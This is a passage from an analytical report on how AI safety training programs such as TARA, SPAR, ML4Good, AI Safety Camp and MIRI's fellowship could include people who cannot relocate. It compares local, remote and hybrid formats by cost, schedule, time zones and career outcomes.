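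A large program such as MATS could measure some of this itself by offering payment for tests to a random half of 2,000 applicants. It would probably detect an effect on completion half as large as the one in Addis Ababa. Finding out whether the extra people were good enough for a place would require repeating the experiment over several cohorts. MATS makes about 57 offers per 1,000 applicants, so one cohort could reliably reveal only a large difference in offers between the two groups.

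## Part-time local training and short workshops

A program that raises its stipend or shortens its application form may still require people to come to Berkeley or London. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) instead trains people on Saturdays in the cities where they already live, so they can keep their jobs. Its founder, Yanni Kyriacos, wrote in a 2024 funding proposal that most technical people in Australia and New Zealand couldn't attend ARENA because they would have to go overseas and take weeks off work. He considered a full-time bootcamp, but estimated that flights and housing would multiply the budget by five to ten.

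### TARA's first cohort

The first course ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March 1 to May 31, 2025. Two of its organisers, Gardner-Challis and Castaing (2025), report in *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline by meeting people where they are* that participants met in their own city on 14 Saturdays, from 9:30 to 5. Each session began with a one-hour lecture, and participants then worked through programming exercises in pairs, with a new partner every week. One teaching assistant helped both cities remotely.

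The material came from ARENA. Participants spent three weeks on the basics of neural networks, five on how language models work inside, and three on evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. They spent the last three weeks on their own projects, such as testing how well models can judge what they know.

ARENA's full course takes five weeks of full-time study. TARA covered about one ARENA day each Saturday, so the whole course would have taken 25 weeks. TARA's organisers left out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and several participants said they missed it. TARA listed the topic again for 2026.

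The organisers admitted 21 of 46 applicants based on their application forms alone. This 46% acceptance rate was eight times the offer rate at MATS in summer 2026. If the form took two hours and an applicant valued their time at $30 an hour, applying would be worthwhile as long as a place was worth about $130 more to them than it cost.

Each participant paid a bond of A$150. Those who attended at least ten sessions and finished a project got A$165 back, and 19 of the 21 did both. A refundable bond tests commitment more fairly than a low stipend does, because people who finish lose nothing, although someone without savings still has to raise the A$150. Everyone paid the bond, so the 90% completion rate doesn't show whether it had any effect.

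Before the project phase, participants studied for an average of 3 hours 25 minutes a week outside the Saturday sessions. Including the seven-and-a-half-hour session, their weekly total was nearly 11 hours, close to the bottom of the 10 to 15 that Kyriacos had expected. Seven people thought the course was about the right length, seven thought it was a little too long, and five thought it was a little too short.

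The TARA course cost A$18,880, or A$899 per participant. Each additional participant would have cost about A$382, until the group needed a second assistant. Gardner-Challis and Castaing note that the total would have been much higher if the venues had not been free and the organisers had not been volunteers or paid from other grants. They still estimate that an in-person fellowship costs 5 to 15 times as much. Much of the difference arises because TARA participants live at home on their own wages, so the course pays no stipend or rent.

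Teaching alone could now cost more than half of the original A$899. TARA advertised for teachers for its second round of 2026 at A$80 an hour for about 13 hours a week, or about A$14,560 over 14 weeks. That is about A$560 per participant if each teacher has 26 participants, the number TARA planned for each assistant in the first round.

### Who can give up fourteen Saturdays?

The engineer in the household budgets would lose $27,600 by spending 12 weeks at MATS. At TARA he would keep his salary and health insurance, and he would need no childcare if his partner was at home on Saturdays. The carer could probably attend too, because her father needs help in the evenings and at night, and she would be back by then.

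A single parent with a small child would find it harder. Fourteen sessions of seven and a half hours require 105 hours of childcare, which would cost $2,625 at $25 an hour, and there is no stipend. She could miss four sessions and still get her bond back, but she would also have to study on weeknights after the child was asleep. Holding sessions on Saturdays also rules out many nurses and shop workers, and Jews who keep the Sabbath.

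TARA reports that 45% of its first participants worked full time. It hasn't published how many had children or looked after a relative, or why two participants didn't finish. The format suits some people with jobs, but there is no evidence yet on how well it suits carers.

### Expansion across Asia and the Pacific

TARA now runs twice a year, according to *Getting into AI Safety*, a notice for a talk by its founder. *Yanni Kyriacos's quick takes* reports that about 75 people were accepted for the round that began in March 2026, in Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Manila, Tokyo and Singapore. With nine places still open, Kyriacos extended the application deadline from January 23 to March 1. TARA therefore had more places than suitable applicants in at least some cities.

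A job-board listing, *Technical Alignment Research Accelerator* (TARA), had also named Taipei as a possible site. TARA chooses cities partly by demand, so Taipei may have had too few strong applicants. For the September to December round, TARA aimed for up to 12 cities, adding Taipei again along with Hong Kong, Auckland, Bangalore, Delhi and Hyderabad.

Local training still depends on where people live, because a city needs enough participants to form a group. An engineer in Pune, for example, would be several hundred kilometres from the nearest Indian site. She would not need a visa to attend, but she could hardly make the trip every Saturday.

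### What the graduates did next

Six months after the first course, TARA found that 29% of graduates had won a further fellowship and 29% had moved into AI safety roles. Within a year, 9 of the 15 graduates it tracked had done one or the other. The share among all 19 graduates could be between 47% and 68%, depending on the outcomes of the four it did not track.

Kyriacos originally aimed for more than half of participants to move into AI safety roles within 12 months. The 9 of 15 figure includes people who won fellowships, so it doesn't show whether TARA met that target.

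It also doesn't show how many of the nine would have had the same outcome without TARA. People who give up 14 Saturdays to study AI safety are unusually motivated, and some would have found another way into the field. Participants estimated, on average, that they had a 42% chance of completing ARENA's material alone. This is some evidence that the course helped, but the estimate is a guess about finishing a curriculum, and people can get jobs without finishing one.

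This problem is common in the field. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, examined 17 talent programs, not including TARA, for *Do AI safety talent programmes work*. None had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. She proposes comparing applicants a program only just accepted with those it only just rejected, since small differences in application scores are weak evidence of differences in ability. Programs could look up most outcomes on LinkedIn.

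TARA could try this with the 25 people it turned down in 2025, though the sample would be very small. If nine of them had found a fellowship or role, their rate would be 36%, compared with 60% for the tracked graduates, and a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Adding the 2026 rounds would make the sample larger.

A commenter who works with ML4Good, which runs short bootcamps, pointed out a limit of this method. He expects the top three people in a bootcamp of 15 to achieve more than the other 12 combined, and a program has no rejected applicants to compare with its top three. Replying to a similar comment, Thomas-Walters said that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. She added that a graduate's new job expands the field only if nobody equally good would otherwise have filled it.

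### Does local training only postpone the move?

Gardner-Challis and Castaing describe TARA as preparation for programs such as MATS and LASR Labs, and they regret not doing more to guide graduates towards them. But if the engineer finishes TARA and gets a place at MATS, he still loses the same $27,600. In the earlier model, the course raises p, his chance of an offer, but doesn't reduce F, the cost of taking part. A higher p also doesn't help someone who can't leave home at all.

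A camp in South Africa provides some direct evidence for the objection. Condor Camp brought together 24 people in November 2024 for a week-long introduction to AI safety careers. According to results Carmen Csilla Medina posted on the funding website Manifund, the number of participants who saw a lack of knowledge as a barrier to entering the field fell from 15 before the camp to 8 afterwards, but the number worried about funding rose from 5 to 10. The most likely explanation is that people who had learned enough to plan a next step also found out what it would cost.

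By the time of Medina's report, a third of participants had applied for entry-level positions. All of these applicants passed the first screening, but only two people, or 8% of participants, reached later stages. The organisers had run similar camps in Brazil. According to their Manifund proposal, *AI Safety Camp South Africa Condor Camp*, 4% of earlier alumni were in AI safety positions.

TARA's graduates offer some evidence against the objection. By September 2025, when Gardner-Challis and Castaing published their report, one had accepted a place on a research program, and three had found part-time AI safety roles through their projects. A part-time role may let someone keep an existing job. Another graduate, Zac Broeren, became TARA's technical program manager while studying for a master's degree in Sydney. TARA says its graduates have won fellowships including SPAR, which is online, and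 LASR Labs, which is in London, but it doesn't report how many of the nine successful graduates had to move.

Australians may also find it easier than most people to move abroad. MATS's Ryan Kidd, who paid for the first course, noted in a comment on Kyriacos's proposal that they can get American and British work visas fairly easily. About 12 Australians had already taken part in MATS. A TARA graduate in Manila or Delhi who did equally well might have nowhere to go next, so the 2025 results may be a poor guide to what the program can achieve in its newer cities.

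Postponing the decision to move has some value even for people who will eventually have to. One of the 19 graduates finished less motivated to work in AI safety, mainly because the material was hard. That person learned this on Saturdays over a few months, without giving up a job or a flat.

### The Sydney AI Safety Fellowship

The Sydney AI Safety Fellowship takes a similar amount of time but is less like a course. From January 10 to March 1, 2026, its fellows were to meet every Saturday from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. for discussions, talks and work on a project of their own, with an optional second day during the week. The organisers provided mentors, lunch and computing, but no stipend, accommodation or visa help. They told hesitant readers, "Don't self-select out," and offered some flexibility to students and senior candidates.

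The first round was held during Australia's Omicron wave of COVID-19. According to *Sydney AI Safety Fellowship Review*, the organisers advertised at the last minute, before they knew how much funding or mentoring they could offer, and received so few applications that they accepted all five. The review concludes that self-selection is strong, because only people serious about AI safety would apply for something so uncertain.

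Three of those five now work in AI safety, and a fourth co-founded an organisation that works on existential risks. This is some of the best evidence for commitment filters. But the organisers think the late notice kept away people who had already made other plans, and nobody knows how good those people were. They also warn that the outcomes don't measure the fellowship's effect, and that the field has since become much more competitive.

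Travel rules visibly affected who applied. New Zealanders who attended would have had to quarantine on their return. Only one person applied from New Zealand, and they would avoid the quarantine because they were going on to the United States.

The review described seven weeks as suitable for students and people between careers, and suggested a separate retreat for busy professionals. The organisers also tried an online version. They judged it much less effective, although several of its participants now work in the field.

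### Programs in other regions

WhiteBox Research was running Saturday training in Manila a year before TARA began. Its five-month fellowship took 10 to 15 hours a week, including an eight-hour Saturday session. Fellows who completed it received about $178. WhiteBox's funding request on Manifund (2024) reports 53 applicants for the first round. WhiteBox accepted 13, and 10 of them went on from two months of training to three months of supervised research.

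The participants were aged 18 to 26 and averaged 21. This was expected, since WhiteBox wanted people early in their careers and recruited partly through mathematics and programming competitions. Their ages show that weekend sessions alone won't bring in experienced people if the organisers look for students.

A full-time course can also be local. Manifund's *Singapore Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (STARA)* proposed a four-week bootcamp for 12 people in Singapore at about $1,275 each. Participants would not have to relocate, but anyone with a job would need a month's leave.

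Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes a three-month mentored research program in Cape Town that ended in April 2026. The organisers accepted about one applicant in 100, a lower rate than at MATS. The ten fellows came from eight countries, including Sudan, India and Brazil, so most still had to move. The location could still matter a great deal to someone from Sudan, if South Africa admits them, because Sudanese citizens currently can't get a J-1 visa to attend a program in Berkeley.

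Recruiting worldwide does less to remove barriers if participants still have to work in the hubs. *Launching Applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship 2025!* invited people from any country and offered $2,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate. But fellows had to work full time and in person at a partner organisation for three to six months, if they could get a visa. The organiser, Impact Academy, offered desks in other AI safety hubs to people whose visas were delayed.

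The shortest local events last a weekend. In 2026 Apart Research, which organises research competitions, held a 48-hour hackathon at 17 sites in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Teams wrote short reports on AI safety or governance. AI Safety México ran sites in Mérida and Guadalajara. This was more work for the organisers, but it reached people who could not have attended an event held in only one of the cities.

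Thirty-three people attended the first evening of the hackathon in Bogotá, according to *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*. Of the 16 who answered a survey, 14 said they were now trying to move into AI safety. The organiser rightly advises caution about that figure, since the most enthusiastic people are the most likely to respond. Two of the winning teams came from Bogotá, which is better evidence that capable people live far from the main AI safety hubs.

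### A week or less away from home

ML4Good's bootcamps last eight days and take about 20 people. *ML4Good Summer 2026 Bootcamps Applications Open* (2026) advertised four bootcamps in Britain and France, two technical and two on governance and strategy, with free teaching, accommodation and meals. Participants paid for their own travel, with some help for those who needed it. ML4Good tries to recruit from the region around each bootcamp and has also held bootcamps in Latin America and Singapore.

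An employee can attend using annual leave, but how much they need depends on the dates. One of the French bootcamps was due to run from a Saturday to the Sunday of the following week, so someone who works Monday to Friday would need five days off. The other three each took up seven working days. BlueDot's *Context Week*, a four-day experiment in Berkeley, ran from Monday to Thursday. Lateral Workshop, a three-day event in the same city for experienced professionals, began on a Friday.

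| Program | Working days off | Nights away |
|---|---|---|
| TARA, in one's own city | 0 | 0 |
| Lateral Workshop, September 11–13 | 1 | 2 |
| Context Week, August 31 – September 3 | 4 | 3 |
| ML4Good, September 26 – October 4 | 5 | 8 |
| ML4Good, the other three bootcamps | 7 | 8 |

These figures exclude travel days, which could double the time off for someone flying to Berkeley for a weekend. Eight nights of replacement care would cost the carer about $1,400 at the rates used earlier, compared with $15,000 for 12 weeks.

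Some people can't attend even an eight-day program on its scheduled dates. ML4Good lets people who passed an earlier selection but could not attend fill out a short form, *Autumn '26 Re-application*, instead of writing a new application. Any program could easily do the same.

In *Experience report ML4Good AI Governance Bootcamp Lyon May*, a project manager from India who lives in Germany describes attending a bootcamp in Lyon. He had no background in machine learning and wanted to find out whether AI governance was worth committing to. His group included lawyers and former consultants. By the end, he could follow technical papers, had made new contacts, and planned to apply for governance jobs and another fellowship. But he still didn't know whether he wanted to work in the field full time, and he warned that a week isn't enough to prepare anyone for alignment research.

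Lateral Workshop was aimed at experienced professionals. *Announcing Lateral Workshop for Experienced Professionals* argues that they usually have useful skills but struggle to understand the field and to find time for long courses. It also argues that the job search is riskier than it looks, because organisations in a small field judge people by similar signs, so someone rejected by one employer is likely to be rejected by others. The organisers covered travel, meals and lodging and promised support afterwards.

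Applicants for Lateral already had to know the basics of AI safety. The announcement supports short events with quotes from people whose careers changed after attending one, and from an organiser who thinks a retreat brought him into the field three months sooner. Most of these people were early in their careers, and the examples are successes, as one would expect in an announcement. Neither Lateral nor Context Week has published results for its own participants.

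### Inviting people by track record

Praxis, a weekend held in Berkeley in August 2026, had no application. The organisers used the results of debating competitions to identify the best debaters of the past two decades and invited them. In *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, Chanden Climaco, one of the organisers, expected 40 people, including 20 national champions. Participants received some reading in advance, then attended talks and discussions with people from the field. Afterwards the organisers helped those who were interested apply for jobs and programs.

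An invitation removes the burden of applying and reaches people who have never heard of the field. It also helps those who underrate themselves, because someone else has already judged them good enough. One proposal for recruiting mid-career professionals includes repeating the approach with mathematicians, physicists and communications specialists, then offering transition grants.

However, it works only for people whose ability is on public record. Debaters are publicly ranked, but hospital managers and chiefs of staff, whom organisations say they need more, are not. Competition records also favour people who had the time and money to compete, so an organiser who relied on these records could miss the carers and people with little money who already can't attend the usual programs.

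The commenter who defended commitment filters also worried that brilliant debaters might persuade the field to pursue the wrong strategy. He disagreed with the proposal's advice to leave the field's internal disagreements out of such workshops and let participants study them later. He thought people can pick up a shallow version of another perspective alone but need help to understand it properly. He expected more benefit from the ideas spreading among debaters than from hiring a few of them.

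Climaco hoped that the guests would "be convinced by" the cause. Organisers with that aim may find it hard to tell whether someone has weighed the arguments or is just excited by the weekend. Other short programs allow more disagreement. Participants in BlueDot's Context Week had to argue for assigned positions. The project manager in Lyon was surprised by how openly people there disagreed about which approaches matter.

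No results from Praxis are available yet. The most useful figures would be how many guests are working on AI safety a year later and how many wanted to but could not. A debater in Chicago with two children can attend a weekend in Berkeley far more easily than the three-month fellowship that might follow.

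## Remote and hybrid research programs

Some research programs let people work from home for most or all of the program. The largest is SPAR, which pairs newcomers with mentors online for three months. According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, participants in spring 2026 could commit 5 to 20 hours a week, and mid-career professionals could apply alongside undergraduates. Participants did not have to relocate, get a visa or leave a job.

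The engineer in the household budgets would keep his salary and health insurance while doing SPAR. If he chose ten hours a week, he could work two hours each weekday evening once his child was asleep. The carer has a full-time job and her father needs her in the evenings, so she would have to do most of the same ten hours at weekends.

SPAR, which is run by the nonprofit Kairos, was unpaid in 2025. Kairos' 2026 job advertisement, *Head of SPAR*, lists stipends as one of several changes the nonprofit is considering.

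AI Safety Camp has a similar design. Someone with research experience proposes a project and recruits a team, which works on it online. The 2026 camp ran from January to April, and Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)* lists 27 projects and an expected workload of ten hours a week. AI Safety Camp wrote in its call for project leaders that it had no money for stipends, and that if it received some, it would pay only participants in low-income countries.

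That restriction makes sense when money is short. The 2026 projects lasted 14 weeks, or about 140 hours of work per participant. The researcher in the household budgets takes home about $6 an hour, so roughly $800 would replace her pay for that time. The engineer would need nearly $9,000 after tax.

Future Impact Group (FIG) runs a 12-week remote fellowship in AI governance, technical safety and philosophy. The group's *Our Fellowship* asked for 5 to 10 hours a week in 2025, and a later listing, *FIG Winter 2025 Fellowship*, asked for at least 8. Remote participants can also work with senior researchers. In early 2026, *FIG Fellowship with Yoshua Bengio* advertised part-time places writing papers with Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

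These programs attract some people with established careers. On a funding page for AI Safety Camp, a donor who had worked on national security for the US government wrote that his camp project was a big part of his decision to move into AI safety full time. A donor's comment is likely to be favourable, but he is the kind of mid-career applicant who might not have spent three months in Berkeley to find out whether to make that move.

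### More places, but also more applicants

SPAR's fall 2025 round had 309 participants in 55 countries working on 80 projects, according to Kairos. SPAR announced that its spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects, with mentors from organisations such as Google DeepMind, RAND and the UK AI Security Institute. An in-person program would need hundreds of desks and beds to grow this much.

Demand has grown even faster. Kairos (2026) reported 6,000 applications for SPAR's latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. If it accepted 500, about 8% of applicants would get a place. Yeedrag put the acceptance rate for fall 2025 at around 18%. Kairos adds that many of the extra applications were weaker, so a strong applicant's chances may have fallen less than the overall rate.

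Remote programs still need mentors. *Head of SPAR* lists more than 400 participants and 130 mentors per round, or about three participants per mentor. MATS has just over one fellow per mentor, so a SPAR participant probably gets less of a mentor's attention, although this depends on how many hours each mentor gives. Kairos plans to hire research managers to support its less experienced mentors. It has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for all its programs over two years.

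### A short stay followed by work at home

In hybrid programs, participants meet briefly in person and then do their research remotely. MARS, a program for students and people early in their careers, began its 2025 round with a week in Cambridge, England. Participants then worked remotely for 8 to 15 or more hours a week until late September. Cambridge AI Safety Hub, which runs MARS, described that round as volunteer-based. For 2026, it moved the opening week to Oxford.

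An employee can attend the opening week by taking five days of annual leave, and the carer would pay about $1,250 for replacement care. Someone who needs a visa to visit Britain still has to get one, and the application and the trip to an embassy are much the same for one week as for twelve.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed its 2026 governance fellowship as a full-time hybrid program. Fellows would spend one week in Berkeley, with flights and housing paid, and then work from home for seven weeks. MIRI offered $1,200 a week for 40 hours' work but could not sponsor visas. People who already lived near Berkeley could use its office throughout, so living nearby was still an advantage.

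MIRI also planned to set the dates around applicants' availability, between February and August. A teacher who could not leave in January might have managed eight weeks in the summer. One aim was to find people to hire full time, which suggests that MIRI thought it could judge researchers well enough remotely. It wanted applicants who already had research or policy experience and could work alone for long stretches, so the program was less suited to beginners.

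Of the people in the household budgets, the carer gains most from a full-time remote place, because she would be at home to look after her father. MIRI's stipend totals $9,600 for eight weeks. With the same tax rates and insurance costs as before, and one week of extra care during her stay in Berkeley, she would lose $1,850, or about $230 a week, compared with about $1,000 a week at MATS.

The engineer would lose $17,840, or $2,230 a week, barely less than the $2,300 a week he would lose at MATS. Working from home spares him most of the extra childcare costs, but he still gives up his salary and insurance, and MIRI's stipend is lower. He needs part-time hours or higher pay much more than he needs a remote position.

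Some hybrid programs pay experienced people more. Prime Progress' *2026 AI Policy Fellowship applications now open, offering $22,000* describes a policy fellowship that began with a residency in Washington from June 1 to 12. Fellows could then work from home or stay in Washington for the remaining ten weeks. Senior fellows received $22,000 and others $15,000.

AI companies also offer remote places. OpenAI's pilot fellowship, which runs from September 14 to February 5, pays a monthly stipend and lets fellows work remotely or from a workspace in Berkeley, according to the listing *Safety Fellowship*. The listing does not give visa rules, so it is unclear where remote fellows may live. Anthropic's listing, *AI Safety Fellow*, limits remote work to the United States, Britain and Canada, so a qualified mother in Nairobi could not take part from home.

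| Program | Weekly hours | Time away from home | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR, spring 2026 | 5–20 | None | None in 2025 |
| AI Safety Camp, 2026 | About 10 | None | None |
| Future Impact Group, winter 2025 | 8 or more | None required | Not listed |
| MARS, 2025 | 8–15 or more after the first week | 1 week | None |
| MIRI, 2026 | 40 | 1 week | $1,200 a week |
| Washington policy fellowship, 2026 | Full-time | 2 weeks | $1,250 or $1,833 a week |
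| OpenAI, 2026–27 | Not listed | None required | Monthly stipend, amount not listed |
| Anthropic, mid-2026 | Full-time | None required in three countries | $3,850 a week in the US |

Of the eight programs in this table, those open to people almost anywhere mostly pay nothing, and those that pay well usually require fellows to enter or live in a rich country. A paid, part-time remote program open worldwide would suit more of the people whom in-person programs exclude, but none of the eight clearly fits that description.

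### Working across time zones

Remote participants can still have to work at night if a program keeps another time zone's hours. In winter, Manila is 16 hours ahead of Berkeley, so a 9-to-5 day in Berkeley runs from 1 a.m. to 9 a.m. in Manila. Nairobi is only three hours ahead of London, so 9-to-5 workdays in those two cities overlap for five hours.

| City | A 9-to-5 day in Berkeley, local time | Hours shared with Berkeley | A 9-to-5 day in London, local time | Hours shared with London |
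|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Noon – 8 p.m. | 5 | 4 a.m. – noon | 3 |
| London | 5 p.m. – 1 a.m. | 0 | 9 a.m. – 5 p.m. | 8 |
| Nairobi | 8 p.m. – 4 a.m. | 0 | Noon – 8 p.m. | 5 |
| Delhi | 10:30 p.m. – 6:30 a.m. | 0 | 2:30 – 10:30 p.m. | 2.5 |
| Manila | 1 – 9 a.m. | 0 | 5 p.m. – 1 a.m. | 0 |

Even a mentor in Berkeley and a participant in Manila can hold a weekly call, since 4 p.m. in Berkeley is 8 a.m. the next day in Manila. Short questions, which someone in the next room might answer in five minutes, are harder. If the participant gets stuck at 10 a.m., it is 6 p.m. in Berkeley and the mentor has probably gone home. The mentor replies the next morning, while the participant is asleep, and the participant loses a working day.

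Teams spread over three continents have no good time to meet. A call at 3 p.m. in Berkeley is at 11 p.m. in London and 7 a.m. in Manila. Moving it to 8 a.m. in Berkeley makes it 4 p.m. in London but midnight in Manila.

Chauvin, Choudhury and Fang (2024), in *Working Around the Clock*, studied this problem at a large multinational company. They used the weeks when some countries change their clocks and others do not, which shifts the time difference between two offices by an hour while the people and their work stay the same. When colleagues' working days overlapped less, they communicated live less often. Some employees made up part of the loss by talking outside business hours, but women were less likely than men to do this.

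Women do more of the care at home in most countries, which plausibly explains the difference. The Berkeley workday starts at 8 p.m. in Nairobi, when parents there are putting their children to bed. The carer also could not take regular evening calls if her mentor lived several time zones to the west. A mentor who treats taking late-night calls as a sign of commitment would therefore underrate some of the people who benefit most from remote programs.

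Programs can avoid many time-zone conflicts by letting small teams set their own hours. AI Safety Camp teams meet once a week and otherwise work when they choose. A SPAR applicant in Nairobi can look for a mentor in Cambridge or Oxford instead of one in California. This would be easier if every project listed the mentor's time zone and the usual hour of the weekly call.

Events for a whole program are harder to schedule. SPAR ends each round with an online Demo Day, where participants present their work to people from AI safety organisations. SPAR (2025) scheduled the May 2025 Demo Day for 10 a.m. to 2:30 p.m. Pacific time. That was 8 p.m. to 12:30 a.m. in Nairobi and 1 to 5:30 a.m. in Manila, so people in both cities had to stay up for one of the best chances to meet an employer. A second session starting at 4 p.m. Pacific time would have begun at 7 a.m. in Manila.

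### The case for working in person

Hybrid programs put their in-person time at the start partly because people find it easier to work apart once they know each other. MATS and Constellation think a week in person is not enough. MATS encourages fellows to work from a hub even during the extension, when they are allowed to go home. Constellation, which allows no remote places, serves lunch and dinner every weekday so that visiting fellows can easily discuss their research with others.

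Informal in-person contact matters most to newcomers, who often do not know which question to ask, or that an idea failed two years ago and nobody published the result. They may learn this at lunch from someone who is not their mentor, but they would be unlikely to book a video call with that person. Someone who sees them work every day may also write a more convincing reference than someone who gets weekly updates.

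Kairos built SPAR, which is remote, into the largest program in the field, then took over a series of short in-person workshops. It now considers such workshops the best way it knows to move people who have already encountered AI safety into full-time work. This is the organisers' judgement, without a published comparison, but they have little reason to exaggerate the value of meeting in person because they also run a large remote program.

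Research on science and invention supports the case for working in person. *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2023) analysed 20 million research articles and 4 million patent applications from the past half-century. It measured how often later work cited a paper or patent without also citing the earlier work it built on, which suggests that it opened a new direction. Teams spread across cities were less likely to produce breakthroughs than teams in one place. This held across fields, periods and team sizes.

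Lin and colleagues also found that researchers in different cities mostly worked together on later, technical tasks such as analysing data. They were less likely to develop the idea or design the study together, perhaps because early ideas are hard to put in writing. AI safety has many unsettled questions about what to study and how, so it may depend heavily on this early work.

The comparison is observational, and teams may work remotely because of the kind of project they have. For example, if a biologist in Boston needs one measurement from a laboratory in Zurich, the two groups will divide a technical task that has already been designed. Most newcomers to AI safety also begin with a project that their mentor has largely chosen. For a first project, careful analysis and a finished paper may matter more than a breakthrough.

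Evidence on junior staff is more relevant to the purpose of a fellowship. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023) studied software engineers at a large American company whose main campus had two buildings several blocks apart. Some teams sat together in one building, and others were split between the two. While the offices were open, engineers on the one-building teams received 22% more online feedback on their code than engineers on the split teams. Most of this advantage disappeared when everyone worked remotely during the pandemic.

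That last result makes the finding more convincing, because the teams in one building would probably have kept exchanging more feedback from home if they had simply been friendlier or better managed. Younger and newer engineers gained the most feedback from sitting near their teams.

Engineers who sat together also wrote less code, especially senior engineers, who spent more of their time helping others. Pay for engineers who sat together rose more slowly at first but faster in the long run. Similarly, fellows may learn more in an in-person program, but mentors give up some of their own research, and mentors are already in the shortest supply.

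Emanuel and colleagues also found that when just one member of a team worked in the other building, the engineers who still sat together gave each other less feedback, possibly because they moved their conversations into online meetings to include the distant colleague. Some in-person programs allow remote exceptions, and one remote fellow in a stream of five could similarly reduce what the other four learn from each other. Mentors therefore have a fair reason to hesitate over such requests, even from excellent applicants. A stream in which everyone is remote would avoid this problem.

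### What hybrid working preserves

The most relevant randomised trial of hybrid working found no loss of performance. *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) studied 1,612 employees of a Chinese technology company. For six months, half could work from home two days a week, while the rest came to the office every day. The hybrid group was a third less likely to quit, and the difference was clearest among women, people with long commutes and non-managers.

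Bloom and colleagues found no difference in performance reviews or promotions over the next two years, and software engineers in the two groups wrote similar amounts of code. The company's managers had expected hybrid work to reduce productivity by 2.6% on average, but after the trial they thought it had raised productivity by 1%. Program organisers who have never supervised anyone remotely may also be too pessimistic.

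The trial supports letting fellows work from home two days a week, as Constellation in effect already does. Employees in the trial still spent three days a week in the office, so this arrangement could help a mother who lives an hour from Berkeley but not one who lives in Denver. The employees also already had jobs at the company and knew its work, unlike a newcomer who spends one week with a mentor and eleven at home. The trial therefore provides little evidence for programs like MARS and MIRI's.

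The American and Chinese results can both be right. People who already know their jobs may lose little by working from home two days a week, while beginners lose feedback when they are apart from their teams all week. If so, remote participation should suit an experienced manager or researcher better than a recent graduate. Programs currently do almost the opposite. SPAR and MARS take many beginners remotely, while Constellation requires established researchers to come to Berkeley.

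The effects of being in person can also be easy to confuse with those of working full time. LASR Labs recommends its London program to people who want the rigour that a full-time team of three or four makes possible. A SPAR participant who chose ten hours a week in spring 2026 would have worked about 130 hours, compared with 480 for a MATS fellow. If the fellow learned more, the extra 350 hours might explain much of the difference.

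### What fellows think helped them

A 2025 MATS survey of former fellows gives some idea of which benefits need an office. An analysis on the MATS selection-data website counts how many of 123 respondents said MATS had helped them in each way.

| Benefit | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
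| Individual support from staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

A remote program can provide most of these benefits. A mentor can teach skills and write a reference from another country, and an employer who respects the program may not care where a fellow worked. Professional connections, which about a fifth of the answers mention, probably depend most on attending in person. But the categories overlap, since a fellow may have learned skills from others in the same office.

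The replies came mostly from fellows who had attended in person and stayed in touch with MATS, so they show what those fellows valued rather than what remote fellows missed. The analysis also contradicts itself, because its commentary ranks connections and credentials ahead of skills.

### Do remote places lead to the same careers?

The most detailed evidence on careers after a remote program comes from AI Safety Camp. Its organisers commissioned an assessment from Holton and Yagudin of Arb Research, whose directors had attended the camp. They traced 101 people from three camps held entirely online. Not counting camp projects, 21 published work on AI or AI safety for the first time after the camp. Holton and Yagudin then excluded those with earlier experience in related research, which left eight people (7.9% of the 101) who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

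By comparison, about 80% of former MATS fellows work in AI safety, but that figure includes people who were heading into the field anyway, whom Holton and Yagudin tried to leave out of theirs. The two figures therefore don't show that the in-person program is ten times as effective. Holton and Yagudin also surveyed former participants from all the camps, and 17 of the 24 who replied had jobs or side projects in AI safety. By that looser standard, the camp's success rate is 71%, though only about a tenth of former participants replied and some had attended camps in person.

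Kairos identified about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after attending one of its programs. It has trained more than 1,000 people, so the share is 8% or less. Kairos calls the count conservative, and many participants had only just finished or were still at university. The total also includes its in-person workshops and its support for student groups, so the share for SPAR alone could be higher or lower.

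Comparing in-person and remote programs would be unfair even if both used identical measures, because they admit different people. Suppose 60% of the people an in-person program admits would have found work in the field without it, and the program raises this to 70%. A remote program admits beginners, of whom only 10% would have found such work, and raises this to 25%. The in-person program would look better, with 70% of its former participants working in the field compared with 25%, although the remote program led to 15 additional people per 100 finding such work and the in-person program only 10.

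Location can also cause this bias. Some people choose remote programs because they cannot leave home, but most of the jobs are in the hubs. A father in Manila might learn as much from SPAR as anyone in Berkeley and still find no employer willing to hire him to work from Manila. This would count against the remote program, even though he went without a job because employers required him to move.

Some people also join both kinds of program, as yeedrag did with SPAR and Astra. If he goes on to work in AI safety, both programs can count him as a success. SPAR may have helped him get into Astra, or he may have been strong enough to get in without it.

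In Holton and Yagudin's middle estimates, the camp spends $12,000 to $30,000 for each researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field. MATS spends $19,200 per fellow on the stipend alone. To match the $30,000 figure, at least 64% of its fellows would have to be people who would otherwise never have joined, and including housing and staff costs would raise that share. This calculation leaves out MATS's other aim of helping people who would have joined anyway to start sooner and do better work.

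The camp is cheap partly because participants are unpaid. If 101 people each gave 140 hours, valued at $30 an hour, their time would be worth about $424,000, or $53,000 for each of the eight who changed career. Much of the cost of an unpaid remote program falls on its participants, the great majority of whom do not end up in the field.

### A fair comparison

A program could find out what the in-person format adds by offering both formats to similar people. MATS, for example, could ask which of its successful applicants would accept either a place in Berkeley or a remote one, then assign them at random within streams whose mentors had agreed to supervise both. Everyone would work 40 hours a week and receive the same stipend, and the program would put remote fellows in their own streams to avoid disrupting the others. Eighteen months later, researchers who did not know each fellow's format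 could judge the fellows' work and check who had a job in the field.

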